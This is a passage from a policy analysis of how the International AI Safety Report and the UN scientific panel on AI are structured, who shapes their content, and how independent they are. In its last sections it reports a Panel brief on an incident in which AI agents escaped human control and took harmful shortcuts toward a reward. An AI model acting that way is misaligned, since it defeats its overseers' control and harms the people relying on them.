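| Funding | The rules do not cover it | The UK provides operational support |
| Secretariat | The UK, with help from Mila | Agree on a future host |

The government nominees serve as representatives, unlike members of the UN Panel, who serve in a personal capacity. Their backgrounds vary. A July 2025 membership list in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice includes a professor from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a lawyer from the US Department of Commerce and a senior Sony executive nominated by Japan. Besides advising Bengio, they are supposed to promote the findings in their own countries. The recent editions describe their contribution to the text as "technical feedback only".

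Bengio had formal authority over the report's scope, but early choices by governments and the panel affected its content more than comments on a draft could. Governments set some limits before any scientist started writing. At Bletchley they asked for a report about safety, and Bengio writes in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* that the report made no policy recommendations, "as requested". In the interim report, he thanked the panel for "initially shaping the report's scope" before it commented on the full draft.

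The British staff also have more access than any adviser. Under the rules, they help recruit the writers, gather the panel's comments, coordinate the resulting edits and advise Bengio on making the text suitable for policymakers. Nobody has shown that they used this access to change a finding, and Bengio (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, wrote that the UK had agreed to the scientists' "complete independence". But the secretariat works inside a government with its own AI policy, and no other government has an equivalent role.

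The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* page goes further than Bengio and claims there was "no industry or government influence over the content". That can't be literally true, because the same page describes "valuable input" from industry leaders during the review, and the writers included feedback where they thought it necessary. A more defensible claim is that neither companies nor governments could insist on a change.

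The rules do not require anyone to publish the comments or the writers' replies, so outsiders can't check how much influence the comments had or trace them as Crippa and Bayer did for the IPCC. The rules do call for an open process, but they make an exception for government confidentiality and classified information.

Most of the authority that governments lack belongs to the chair. The rules do not specify who appoints him, how long his term lasts or how anyone could remove him. In practice, the UK chose Bengio and announced in January 2025 that he would continue for that year. His views on AI risk are well known. In July 2026, as co-chair of the UN Panel, he said that science cannot currently guarantee that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). Readers who think he is too alarmed may discount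 the report because he has the final say over it.

The choice of contributors partly addresses this concern. The senior advisers include Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who is sceptical of many predictions about catastrophic AI. His frequent co-author Sayash Kapoor was one of the writers in 2026. The rules also require the report to explain where experts disagree and why. But Bengio chose these contributors and can overrule them.

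### The Irish objection

When advisers disagree about the content, Bengio and the secretariat first look for consensus. If they can't find it, Bengio decides. The advisers then see a near-final version, and any who still disagree can have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix.

The appendix to the interim report contains two such notes, both from Ciarán Seoighe, the Irish representative and deputy director general of Science Foundation Ireland. But in an interview with Business Post before publication, he had called the project crucial to avoiding a last-minute rush to regulate AI (*UK-led AI risk report will avoid ‘late scramble’ on safety*).

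In his first note, he objected that the report's general tone was "excessively negative". The report stated that the future of AI was not predetermined, but he thought its language could suggest a bleak outlook for humanity whatever anyone did. He worried that this would weaken the report's effect on policymakers.

In the second note, he asked future editions to assess how generative AI affects education, democratic processes and the supply of information. He also wanted them to discuss human rights assessments, which organisations can carry out before they develop or deploy an AI system, and called their absence from the report a significant omission.

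Seoighe did not dispute any particular finding. His complaint about tone was partly about scope. A report that examines risks and mostly leaves out benefits will sound negative even if every sentence is accurate, so softer wording would have helped only a little.

Unlike the delegates' objections in Berlin, Seoighe's objection removed nothing from the text, and readers could compare the objection with the text and judge for themselves. But it appears in the notes on page 86, after the conclusion, where an official who reads only the executive summary would miss it.

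Neither of the later full editions has an appendix of differing views. The advisers may have been satisfied with the text or seen little value in a note that would change nothing. Seoighe stayed on the panel. When the January 2025 edition came out, he described his role as a conduit to Ireland's AI experts, according to Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’* (2025).

A note of dissent is more useful to a government that accepts most of the report than to one that does not want its name on the report at all.

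### What the design gained and what it left out

The clearest gain was speed. Bengio's team published the interim version about six months after Bletchley, a small fraction of the time an IPCC assessment takes. The lack of government approval explains only part of the difference, because the Safety Report also covers a narrower subject and a younger literature, and its rules allow sources that have not been peer reviewed. But Bengio's authority clearly helped when news arrived late. His team finished writing the first full edition on 5 December 2024. OpenAI then released early test results for a model called o3, which did much better than any earlier model on several hard tests of programming and reasoning. Bengio did not need to negotiate wording with 30 governments, so he could add a note at the front of the report, published the following month, warning readers that AI had gained capabilities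 since the writing ended.

He has used the same freedom to narrow the report's focus. In the foreword to the 2026 edition, he explained that rigorous analysis is especially valuable for emerging risks because they are uncertain, and that a narrower report would complement the work of the UN Panel.

Chinese experts have also stayed involved in the report. China has had a nominee since the first panel, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University are senior advisers. In May 2024 the UK government quoted Yao calling the interim report "timely and authoritative". The design probably made it easier for China to take part, because sending an adviser does not commit a government to anything the report says. China's presence on the panel therefore does not mean that its government accepts the findings. The design cannot fully explain China's participation, since the United States left even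 though the same terms applied to it.

Critics mainly object that governments need an invitation to join the report's panel, that one country sponsors the work, and that the report covers only risks. Under the rules, the panel's membership should be reconsidered after each summit, but its countries in May 2024 were still those the UK had invited to Bletchley. By February 2026 the OECD had joined, the United States was no longer a member, and the list was otherwise unchanged. A government without an invitation has no published way to apply. It can use the report, but it can't nominate an adviser or record its disagreement.

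The UK has in effect conceded the second point by promising to look for an international home. A single government sponsor can provide staff quickly and doesn't need a budget vote like the one that nearly stopped the IPCC's work. But the UK could also withdraw its support, and the rules contain no plan for that.

The objection about scope has become stronger over time. In 2024 Bengio said he wanted the next report to give more detail on AI's environmental impact and on the "AI divide" that keeps many people from sharing in AI's benefits. The 2025 edition had a section on the environment and another on the divide in AI research and development. The 2026 edition has neither, and it leaves broader concerns such as human rights, fairness and privacy to bodies like the UN Panel. This moves the report away from what Seoighe had asked for.

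Governments can still raise such concerns in the forewords. The interim report and both full editions open with forewords by Bengio and by ministers from the UK and the country hosting the next summit. In 2026 the Indian minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote that for India and the Global South safety was closely tied to inclusion, and that fair access to computing power and data was essential. These political statements are separate from the scientists' text, so they leave their independence intact, but they also do little to put access on the scientific agenda.

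### How the United States came off the list

The American government took part for most of the report's history. Saif Khan of the Department of Commerce was its nominee for the interim report and the January 2025 edition. After the change of administration, the department replaced Khan with Abby Warren, who was listed as the nominee in July 2025. The key updates of October and November still described a panel of 30 countries.

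The February 2026 edition does not list the United States among the countries that nominated advisers. Bengio confirmed that the United States had declined to back the report. He said American officials had given feedback on earlier versions but would not sign the final one. The Department of Commerce did not respond to a request for comment, so there is no official explanation.

Washington may have objected to something in the text, or it may have been withdrawing from international bodies in general. It had announced its departure from the IPCC and IPBES the month before the Safety Report came out. Nine days after the release, it opposed the appointment of the UN Panel and asked for a recorded vote, as UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* describes. The timing weakly favours the second explanation. But American officials had stayed long enough to comment on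 drafts, and they objected to the UN Panel on the grounds that it exceeded the UN's mandate, which does not apply to a report that the UN does not run.

It is also unclear what the United States refused to do. The published rules let a government's nominee advise, comment and record a disagreement, but they have no procedure for the government to sign or endorse the report. Each edition carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it, so even a country on the list has not formally agreed to the findings.

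The report's publicity had suggested something stronger. In October 2025, PR Newswire's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025) described the report as "backed by over 30 countries and international organisations". By February 2026, the International AI Safety Report described itself as backed by an Expert Advisory Panel with nominees from those countries and organisations, which is more accurate. "Backing" here means little more than letting the report use a country's name, and Washington probably withheld that permission.

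Even so, a government's name on the report matters politically, because a government can more easily ignore a report it has declined to put its name to. Bengio said that wider international agreement would be better.

The refusal probably did not change the text, because no government could block publication or delete a passage. The report still drew on American expertise. Its writers in 2026 included researchers from Stanford, Harvard and MIT, and its reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

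The largest visible change in that edition was its narrower scope. Bengio's reasons for narrowing it were unrelated to the US government. The planning phase ran from February to July 2025, when the United States still had a nominee.

The writers may have accepted some American comments on earlier drafts before the US government decided to leave, and those changes would have stayed in the report. Some may have corrected errors and others may have weakened a finding. Readers could tell the difference only if the secretariat published the drafts and comments.

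## How did states set the terms of the UN panel?

The idea for the UN Panel came from the High-Level Advisory Body on AI, a temporary expert group that UN Secretary-General António Guterres convened in 2023. In September 2024, the group recommended a scientific panel like those that assess climate change and atomic radiation, and a regular policy dialogue that would draw on the panel's work, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS.

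Later that month, world leaders agreed to create both as part of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact*, a wider agreement on digital technology. The Compact calls the inclusive participation of all states and other stakeholders its "cornerstone". But the leaders left later talks to decide who would choose the Panel's members and what governments could ask of them. The UN ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain led those talks, which took eight months.

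### What each side wanted

In February 2025 the Group of 77 and China, the bloc of 134 developing countries for which Oweke negotiated, asked for a structure like the IPCC's (Group of 77, 2025). Government representatives would sit in a plenary, states would elect a bureau, and independent experts would contribute to the working groups. The Group also wanted the Panel to be able to commission studies on gaps in knowledge, particularly for developing countries.

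In a second statement, on 14 March, the Group of 77 (2025) argued that balancing "political legitimacy and scientific credibility" required several tiers, with separate, defined roles for states and scientists. It wanted fair geographical representation in every tier, and fellowships or training to help the Global South take part. In the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), the facilitators had suggested open nominations under a selection committee. The Group rejected the committee as unnecessary, since states would elect the bureau themselves.

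Neither statement asked for governments to approve the Panel's findings. Oweke says the bloc wanted a "tenuous link" through which governments could give administrative and governance guidance, and a larger role in nominating experts. But the IPCC's plenary approves summaries, so a similar body for AI would have given governments an obvious place to ask for the same power.

According to Oweke, countries of the Global North "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence. The EU saw the Panel's scientific independence as a source of legitimacy and said it had consistently put that independence first.

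A few larger states have used the IPCC's consensus rule to hold up a timetable that most of the poorest countries want, and this deadlock supports the northern countries' caution. A plenary like the IPCC's might have given China and the United States more power over the AI Panel than most members of the Group of 77 would have had.

Excluding governments, however, affects countries unequally. A country with large AI companies and well-funded universities can influence the Panel through the research the Panel reviews, even if its diplomats never speak to a member, while a country with neither depends more on formal channels. The Group did not make this argument directly in its statements, but it complained of "information asymmetries" and asked for a guaranteed place for developing countries.

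### From two committees to one list

The facilitators published their first full text, known as the zero draft, on 19 March 2025. It divided the Panel into two tiers, which CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*, a summary from a civil-society project, describes:

- The Secretary-General would appoint an Expert Committee of 20, which would choose the research areas, set up working groups and oversee everything the Panel published.
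- The General Assembly would elect an Advisory Committee of 40, which would contribute to the work under the Expert Committee's lead.

The Assembly would have given each of the UN's five regional groups eight of the 40 advisory seats. Members of both committees would have served in a personal capacity, so states could have elected the advisers but not instructed them. The advisers would have had no final say over the text. This offered developing countries representation without the government plenary they had asked for. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, suggested giving the 40 seats to governments instead.

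The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) liked the small Expert Committee because it could move quickly. The ICC (2025) also asked for private-sector experts on the Panel and for a clear statement that the Panel would distil existing research rather than conduct its own. The adopted resolution confines the Panel to existing research, so the Group of 77 did not get the commissioned studies it wanted. The ICC had also asked negotiators to remove a reference to "model biases" from the mandate. The final text omits it, although nothing shows that the ICC's request was the reason.

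The first revision, of 15 May, merged the two committees into a single panel of 40 and added two bodies. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* describes a "Plenary on AI", a subsidiary of the General Assembly that would meet twice a year, discuss the Panel's work and give it input. An Independent Appointment Committee of 20 would choose the Panel's members. The plenary would elect ten of the committee's members from states' nominees, and the Secretary-General would appoint the other ten. This draft came closer than any other published draft to what the Group of 77 wanted.

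The second revision, released less than three weeks later, dropped both new bodies. CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* explains that the Secretary-General would instead run an open call and recommend a closed list of 40 people for the Assembly to appoint. The facilitators kept the 40 seats and the Assembly's role from the plan for the Advisory Committee, and the Secretary-General's role from the plan for the Expert Committee. But the Assembly could no longer choose among candidates, which an election would have allowed.

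Global Partners Digital (2025), a human rights organisation, called this version a "clear regression" and its appointment process "more state-centric". Under the first revision, states would have elected only half of the committee that chose the Panel's members, whereas the whole Assembly now had the final say on them. This version did, however, remove the plenary of states, which would have given governments a regular channel to the Panel.

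The later changes to the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* were smaller, but they affected who could join the Panel and what it could study:

| Issue | Zero draft (19 March) | Second revision (4 June) | Third revision (24 June) | Fourth revision (17 July) | Adopted text (26 August) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominations by states | Invited, along with others | "Due consideration" | "Due consideration" | No mention | "Due consideration" |
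| Geography | Equal regional seats on the Advisory Committee | Balance | Balance, and at most two members per nationality | Balance, and at most two per affiliation | Balance, and at most two per nationality or affiliation |
| Disclosure of interests | Required | Encouraged | Required | Required | Required |
| Military AI | No exclusion in the operative paragraphs | Mentioned only as outside the Compact | Outside the resolution's focus | Outside the Panel's activities | Outside the Panel's activities |

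**Nomination and geography.** The third revision of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* introduced a limit of two members per nationality. The fourth revision replaced it with a limit per affiliation, which restricts companies and universities rather than countries, and dropped the reference to states' nominations. The facilitators, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025), circulated that version on 17 July under a silence procedure, meaning it would count as agreed unless a government objected before one o'clock the next afternoon. The adopted text restored both the nationality limit and the nominations clause, so at least one government probably objected. At the adoption, the Group of 77 (2025) stressed "meaningful participation in nomination processes", which suggests that the clause mattered to its members.

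**Conflicts of interest.** The zero draft required candidates to disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that might affect their impartiality. The second revision mentioned "actual, potential and perceived" conflicts but only encouraged candidates to disclose them. The adopted text makes disclosure compulsory again and requires members to keep their disclosures up to date, but it refers only to "all conflicts of interest". A candidate who sees no conflict in a consultancy or a shareholding might therefore leave it out. The resolution also does not require anyone to publish the disclosures, and it does not specify when a member should withdraw from a discussion.

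The exclusion of military AI became firmer with each revision. The second described the Compact as covering the non-military domain, and the fourth limited the Panel's own activities to that domain. Global Partners Digital had already warned in June that the limit might exclude systems with both civilian and military uses, many of which affect human rights. The final wording excludes AI "for military purposes", so the Panel can presumably assess a commercial model that an army also uses, but not the army's use of it. Guterres seems to have hoped for a wider scope. In *Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, a journalist asked him about AI in the war in Gaza, and he replied that he hoped the Panel would help clarify how people were using AI weapons.

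### What the resolution decides

The General Assembly adopted the final text without a vote on 26 August 2025, as resolution A/RES/79/325. Applied to the eight decision stages, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) settles some questions and leaves many others to the Panel or the Secretary-General:

| Stage | What the resolution decides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
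| Nomination | Candidates answer an open call with published criteria, and states may nominate | How much a state's nomination counts |
| Appointment | The Secretary-General recommends 40 people and the Assembly appoints them for three years | Who screens the applicants, and whether members can serve again |
| Scope | The opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI | Which topics the Panel covers each year |
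| Drafting | Members take part in drafting and may consult outside experts informally | How they select evidence and handle disagreement |
| Review | Members take part in reviewing | Whether governments or outside experts see drafts |
| Approval | States have no role | Whether members decide by consensus or by vote |
| Funding | Donors may contribute voluntarily, and their contributions are public | Whether the Panel has a reliable budget, and which donors it should refuse |
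| Secretariat | The Secretary-General arranges support from across the UN | Who leads the staff |

The IPCC and IPBES each have a plenary of member states that sets detailed rules of procedure on matters such as conflicts of interest and report preparation. The UN Panel has no plenary, and the resolution contains no such rules. Oweke says governments couldn't agree on a fuller set of principles and adopted a vague resolution "out of political expediency". The Panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs have to write the rules themselves.

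The Panel is therefore free to choose its methods partly because a negotiation failed. This freedom protects the members from government direction, but it also means that no government has agreed to the methods they choose. The British delegate seemed aware of this problem in February 2026, when he urged the new members to "agree between themselves" how to write reports, use evidence and manage differences of opinion, and to publish the procedures, according to the UN record.

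Governments have one regular channel to the Panel. Up to twice a year, the co-chairs update the General Assembly on their work and "hear views", though the resolution does not oblige them to act on what they hear. The EU used one of these meetings, in June 2026, to press for more independence. According to the *EU Statement* from its diplomatic service (EEAS), it asked how the Panel managed conflicts of interest in practice, given that many members had ties to technology companies, AI labs or national research institutes. It also wanted safeguards to keep those organisations out of the Panel's internal deliberations.

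Money may give states more influence than these meetings do. Under the resolution, the Secretary-General is to support the Panel "within existing resources". In February 2026, a journalist pointed out to Guterres that the UN was talking about running out of money that July, when the Panel's first report was due. Guterres said he had no doubt funding would be found. If the regular budget can't cover the work, the Panel will depend on voluntary donors, who include governments and companies.

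States can also change the Panel's terms. The zero draft said the Assembly "shall" review the Panel during a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact at its eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027. The Group of 77 had said it saw no need for such a review. The adopted clause says the Assembly "may" consider and decide on the continuation of the Panel's terms of reference. It does not require a review, but it leaves the Panel's whole mandate open to change.

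The Assembly could revise its own resolution at any time, so the clause mainly sets an occasion for doing so. That occasion comes early, since the members' terms run until February 2029 and the Panel will probably have published only its preliminary report and one full annual report by the autumn of 2027. Members writing the annual report know that the governments reading it may soon decide the Panel's future. This could make the members more cautious about findings that offend a large group of states, although there is no evidence so far that it has.

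### Choosing 40 people from 2,600

Guterres opened the call for candidates on 25 September 2025 and closed it on 31 October. The United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* required a form completed in English and a CV of up to three pages. The post is unpaid. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, and about one in 65 was selected.

The International Telecommunication Union (which coordinates telecommunications standards), the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, and UNESCO (the UN's education, science and culture agency) reviewed the applications. In *Statement by the Secretary-General*, Guterres called this an independent review. It was independent of governments in that no state sat on a selection committee, but all three bodies belong to the UN system and also provide the Panel's secretariat. The resolution did not require the reviewers to publish a shortlist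 or explain their choices.

Governments could still select candidates before they applied through the open call. A notice on the website of the University of Jijel in Algeria refers to a message from the country's UN ambassador and asks for at least seven applications from each regional conference of universities. Applicants had to submit them by 20 October so that a senior official at the higher education ministry could validate them before they went to the UN. The UN's rules did not prevent Algerian researchers from applying directly, but those at state universities might have hesitated to bypass the ministry.

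The Algerian notice shows only how one government organised its nominations, not how much weight such nominations carried in the UN's selection. The official criteria were expertise, an interdisciplinary perspective, geographical and gender balance, and different levels of technological development, with "due consideration" for states' nominees. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes the selection as based on merit. Without a published account of how the reviewers weighed these criteria, outsiders can't tell how often a government's support was decisive.

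### The vote of February 2026

The list went to the General Assembly on 12 February 2026. The United States asked for a recorded vote, and the Assembly appointed all 40 members by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote.

The developing countries' bloc did not get the plenary it had sought, but it supported the outcome. The Group of 77 (2026) recognised Guterres's efforts to ensure broad geographical representation and regretted that anyone had called a vote. Paraguay and Tunisia belong to the Group but did not follow its position, and the UN record of the meeting contains no explanation from either.

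The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, called the Panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and said that AI governance was not for the UN "to dictate". She also raised concerns about the possible influence of authoritarian governments and objected to "the nontransparent way" in which the UN had chosen the members, according to the Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact*.

The United States' complaint about the mandate is hard to reconcile with the resolution, which limits the Panel to "non-prescriptive" reports. The complaint also came late, because the mandate had been settled the previous August, when the United States let the resolution pass without a vote. It could have forced a vote, as it did at the same meeting on a text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, which it alone opposed, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on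 Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The US position on the Panel may have hardened because of the names on the list, or because by the time of the appointments it had turned against international scientific bodies more generally.

The complaint about transparency has more substance, because the UN disclosed little about how it chose the members. As for authoritarian influence, China has two of the 40 members, Song Haitao and Wang Jian, the same number as the United States. Two members cannot control a report on their own, but that would not satisfy a government that doubts whether experts from authoritarian countries can act freely.

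Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to one member, Andrei Neznamov, an expert on AI regulation and ethics whom the Russian government had nominated. Ukraine's delegate alleged that Neznamov had close links to Russian state institutions, including a management role at a leading state-owned bank, and that these links could create a conflict of interest.

Guterres had presented all 40 as "independent of any government, company, or institution" because they would serve in a personal capacity. That status doesn't end their employment or remove their reasons to please a government at home. Ukraine judged Neznamov by his ties and did not claim that he had received instructions. The personal-capacity rule gave other states little basis for a reply, since the resolution did not require Neznamov's disclosure of interests to be public.

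The Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so Ukraine could not oppose Neznamov without withholding support from the other 39. The zero draft had proposed an election, which would have let states reject a single candidate for the Advisory Committee. But it would also have encouraged states to trade votes for seats and candidates to campaign for governments' support. Voting on a single list reduces that bargaining.

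The Assembly could also appoint the members by majority vote. If it had needed consensus, the United States could have blocked the list. Instead, the United States lost by 115 votes, and the Panel held its first meeting less than three weeks later.

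## How independent is the UN panel in practice?

The UN Panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, 120 days after its first meeting and five days before the Global Dialogue opened in Geneva. No government could vote on the text. But governments had set the date, UN staff helped draft the report, several authors worked for technology companies, and outside donors paid some of the costs.

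### Writing a report in four months

The UN's *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026) gives the fullest account of the panel's work. It is an automatic transcript of a session on 19 June at which Bengio and Ressa answered governments' questions.

The members first agreed on seven themes and set up a working group for each:

- the science of AI and where it is heading
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
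- the economy
- security and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, personal autonomy and child safety
- management and governance

Members ranked the groups they wanted to join. Anyone could read another group's drafts and attend its meetings. A volunteer kept each group on schedule but had no extra say over the content.

In April the Panel met in Madrid for three days, its only in-person plenary before the report came out. The members settled the structure there and created a small editorial group for urgent decisions, with at least one volunteer from each working group. Most members then had two or three online meetings a week, and the Panel counts more than 60 virtual meetings in all. Ressa told the Assembly that the members had roughly a month to argue out the balance between risks and opportunities.

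Three people from the United Nations University helped edit and draft the text. They answered to the Panel on substance and wording and to the university on administrative matters. They also had to keep to the secretariat's timelines and share what they produced, so UN officials could presumably read drafts while members were still working on them. Nine rapporteurs came from five other parts of the UN, including three from UNESCO, two from the human rights office and one from the peacekeeping department. The published staff list does not include their duties. Rapporteurs usually take notes and summarise discussions, which gives them some influence over which points reach a draft.

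At the end, each member read the whole text and signed off on it. Members had devised this step in Madrid, after asking what would happen if one of them objected strongly enough to hold up the report. An objector could have the disagreement stated at the end of the report but could not block publication. Bengio said nobody used the option.

The schedule left little room for outside review. The IPCC normally gives experts eight weeks just to comment on a first draft. Bengio told the Assembly that the Panel might later set up a way to consult outside experts, and the report describes itself as a foundation for "wider consultation with external experts". Scientists outside the Panel therefore probably had no organised chance to correct the text before governments received it.

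### What the safeguards can stop

The Panel's protections work against some kinds of pressure much better than others:

| Safeguard | What it can stop | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Members promise to take no instructions from any government or other source | A ministry or employer telling a member what to write | A member guessing what a ministry or employer would like |
| Members disclose their interests and keep the disclosures up to date | A member hiding a stake from colleagues | Outsiders wondering what the stakes are |
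| The UN does not review or approve findings | Officials or delegates deleting a finished finding | Influence through topics, staff, deadlines and money |
| The Panel limits who can attend meetings and see documents | Diplomats and employers listening in | Doubts about how members settled their disputes |
| No member has a veto | One person blocking a finding | Members softening a finding to win wide agreement |

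The promise comes with the members' legal status as UN "experts on mission", which also makes them subject to UN rules on conduct. This promise gives members a good reason to refuse instructions. But a member who already knows what an employer wants can soften a sentence without breaking the promise. Ukraine's objection to Andrei Neznamov concerned this kind of influence.

How well disclosure works depends on who sees the information and what they do with it. Ressa told the Assembly that disclosures were ongoing and that members openly raised worries about undue influence among themselves. Colleagues who know that a member owns shares in a company can discount that member's enthusiasm for its products, but readers can't. The preliminary report's three-sentence passage on scientific independence covers personal capacity, the promise and the conduct rules. It does not mention disclosure, although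 the website of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI lists it as one of the panel's main safeguards.

When the EU asked how the Panel kept members' employers out of its deliberations, Ressa replied that it strictly limited access to meetings and documents. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) instead asked the Panel to publish meeting summaries, records of its deliberations and its replies to expert feedback. Both requests are reasonable. A Russian or Chinese member may speak more freely in a closed meeting, but outsiders cannot then confirm that the discussion was free.

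The rule against UN approval is the strongest of the five because it prevents deletions like those governments made in Berlin in 2014. Tucker and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether states filtered the Panel's output in a similar way. They were too doubtful on this point, since the Panel's members state in the report that they had full discretion over what to include.

### A deadline set by diplomats

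The General Assembly timed the Panel's reports to inform the Global Dialogue, so the members had to finish by early July whether or not their work was complete. They met the deadline, but called the result a "preliminary report" instead of the "inaugural annual report" that the Panel's website had announced for July 2026. In its press release, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) promised the first comprehensive report for 2027.

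A deadline favours findings that members can agree on quickly, though not any particular government's opinion. Ressa told delegates that when 40 scientists must agree, "you build toward the center", and that contested findings took the most evidence and negotiation. She called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". By her account, at least some members were more worried than the text suggests. Brysse and her co-authors found similar caution among climate scientists.

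The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI followed the diplomatic calendar again in September. It released its first thematic brief, on the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident, as world leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly's High-Level Week. The Panel labelled the text an "advance unedited version". Its members evidently decided that reaching ministers that week mattered more than finishing the editing.

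Governments may also gain influence over what the Panel studies. At the end of the preliminary report, the members wrote that the Panel "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States". The founding resolution does not require this offer, since it lets the Panel choose its own subjects for briefs. The offer does not specify whether one state, a bloc or the whole Assembly may set a task, or whether the members can refuse.

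Governments can choose a question without controlling the answer, as the Nebraska farmers did when they chose what the model of their aquifer should test. The greater danger is that governments will overload the Panel, whose members are unpaid and already give it several hours a week. By setting enough tasks, governments could leave the Panel no time for a subject they would prefer it to ignore, without having to object to that subject.

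In June, EU delegates proposed nine subjects for briefs, ranging from labour markets to malicious use by non-state actors. India asked for equal attention to how developing countries could benefit from AI. The Group of 77 asked whether the report would contain "concrete and actionable recommendations", and Bengio answered that the Panel did not make any because it would quickly become politicised if it did.

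His refusal is modest evidence that the Panel can resist a large bloc. Refusing was fairly easy, because the resolution already limits the Panel to non-prescriptive reports. The other requests probably came too late to affect the July text, since Bengio described the members' sign-off as already complete.

The first brief does not look like a task set by governments either. In July the Panel had listed the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments as likely subjects, two of which were also on the EU's list. It then wrote instead about AI agents escaping human control, because of an incident that summer. The EU had also asked for a brief on cybersecurity, which overlaps with that subject, but the incident explains the choice better than the EU's request does.

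### The office states had not wanted in charge

According to Oweke, states were unwilling during the negotiations to make the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies responsible for supporting the Panel. They preferred to draw on all UN bodies with AI mandates, through an existing interagency working group, and to reserve substantive work for the experts.

The office now coordinates the secretariat through its head, Under-Secretary-General Amandeep Singh Gill. All eight people listed in the report under coordination, fundraising, logistics and communications work for the office, which also helped screen applicants for the Panel. Other agencies take part, as states wanted, but mainly as rapporteurs. The arrangement may comply with the resolution, which left the choice to the Secretary-General, but it gives the office a role close to the one states had tried to deny it.

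The Panel describes the secretariat's role as "enabling" and says it does not direct scientific work. Drafting staff answer to the members on content, which helps protect the Panel's independence. But Tucker and colleagues point out that the digital office has its own policy mandate, and they want a firewall between it and the science. The office promotes UN cooperation on technology, so it would benefit if scientists concluded that the world needed more such cooperation.

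One passage in the preliminary report comes close to such a conclusion. In the governance chapter, the members call it "critical" to have forums where AI developers, governments and scientists can talk. They list existing summits and industry groups, judge each of them partial, and describe a UN-based platform as "one promising option" for hosting a permanent dialogue. The sentence about the UN platform has no reference, although most of the findings around it do. It reads more like advice than a review of research, and Bengio had told the Assembly less than two weeks earlier that the Panel left advice to others.

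Nothing suggests that a UN official wrote the sentence. The members may well believe it, and governments such as Brazil had said much the same in June. But it favours the Panel's host, so readers have good reason to ask who proposed it and what evidence the members considered. They can't find out from the published account of the process.

Other parts of the report fit less well with the idea that UN agencies steered it. UNESCO supplied a third of the rapporteurs, yet Tucker and colleagues complain that the members dwelt on the failings of AI governance instead of building on existing rules such as UNESCO's own recommendation on the ethics of AI.

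The UN also presented the report in a way that could blur the difference between itself and the panel. The members state in the disclaimer that the report does not represent the UN's views. But according to the UN, Secretary-General Guterres introduced it at the launch briefing in New York, and both co-chairs joined by video. A government that distrusts the UN, as the American delegation said it did in February, would have seen the head of the UN presenting the findings.

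### Company employees and company evidence

At least eight of the 40 members hold posts at companies, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members*:

| Member | Post |
|---|---|
| Girmaw Abebe Tadesse | Leads Microsoft's AI for Good Lab in Kenya |
| Joëlle Barral | Leads AI research and healthcare innovation at Google DeepMind |
| Maximilian Nickel | Research director at Meta |
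| Silvio Savarese | Chief scientist at Salesforce, and a professor at Stanford |
| Andrei Neznamov | Managing director at Sberbank, a Russian state-owned bank |
| Román Orús | Co-founder and chief science officer of Multiverse Computing, and a professor in Spain |
| Tuka Alhanai | Founding partner at Ghamut, an AI services firm, and a university researcher in Abu Dhabi |
| Awa Bousso Dramé | Chief executive of CoastGIS, which advises governments and international organisations |

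Oweke presumably had the first four in mind when he doubted that states had kept the big American technology companies out. Several academics on the Panel have founded companies too. Wang Jian founded Alibaba Cloud and now directs a Chinese research laboratory.

The eight panel members from industry cannot outvote the other 32. They could have more influence in a working group, which would have had about six members if each panel member joined only one. They also bring knowledge that academics lack, because few universities can afford to build the largest models. Whether they compromise the panel's independence depends mostly on whether they step aside when their employers' interests are at stake.

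The September brief tested the Panel's independence because at least three members had employers with a stake in its judgment of OpenAI. Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI, and Google DeepMind and Meta compete with it. When it announced the brief, the Panel did not say whether any of these members had stood aside. It did criticise OpenAI, and the first lesson it drew was that "basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked". It called the way companies train AI agents a more serious concern.

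Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, thought the Panel had still been too lenient with OpenAI. They argued that OpenAI had set the agents up to behave as they did by giving them a fixed goal, removing the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforcing few limits, which made harmful shortcuts the logical route. In their view, the brief shifted the blame from the company to the software by describing agents that "willingly took the risk" of losing a reward. They also objected that it discussed legal liability mainly to list its difficulties, such as proving what caused a loss, and spent far more space on technical fixes.

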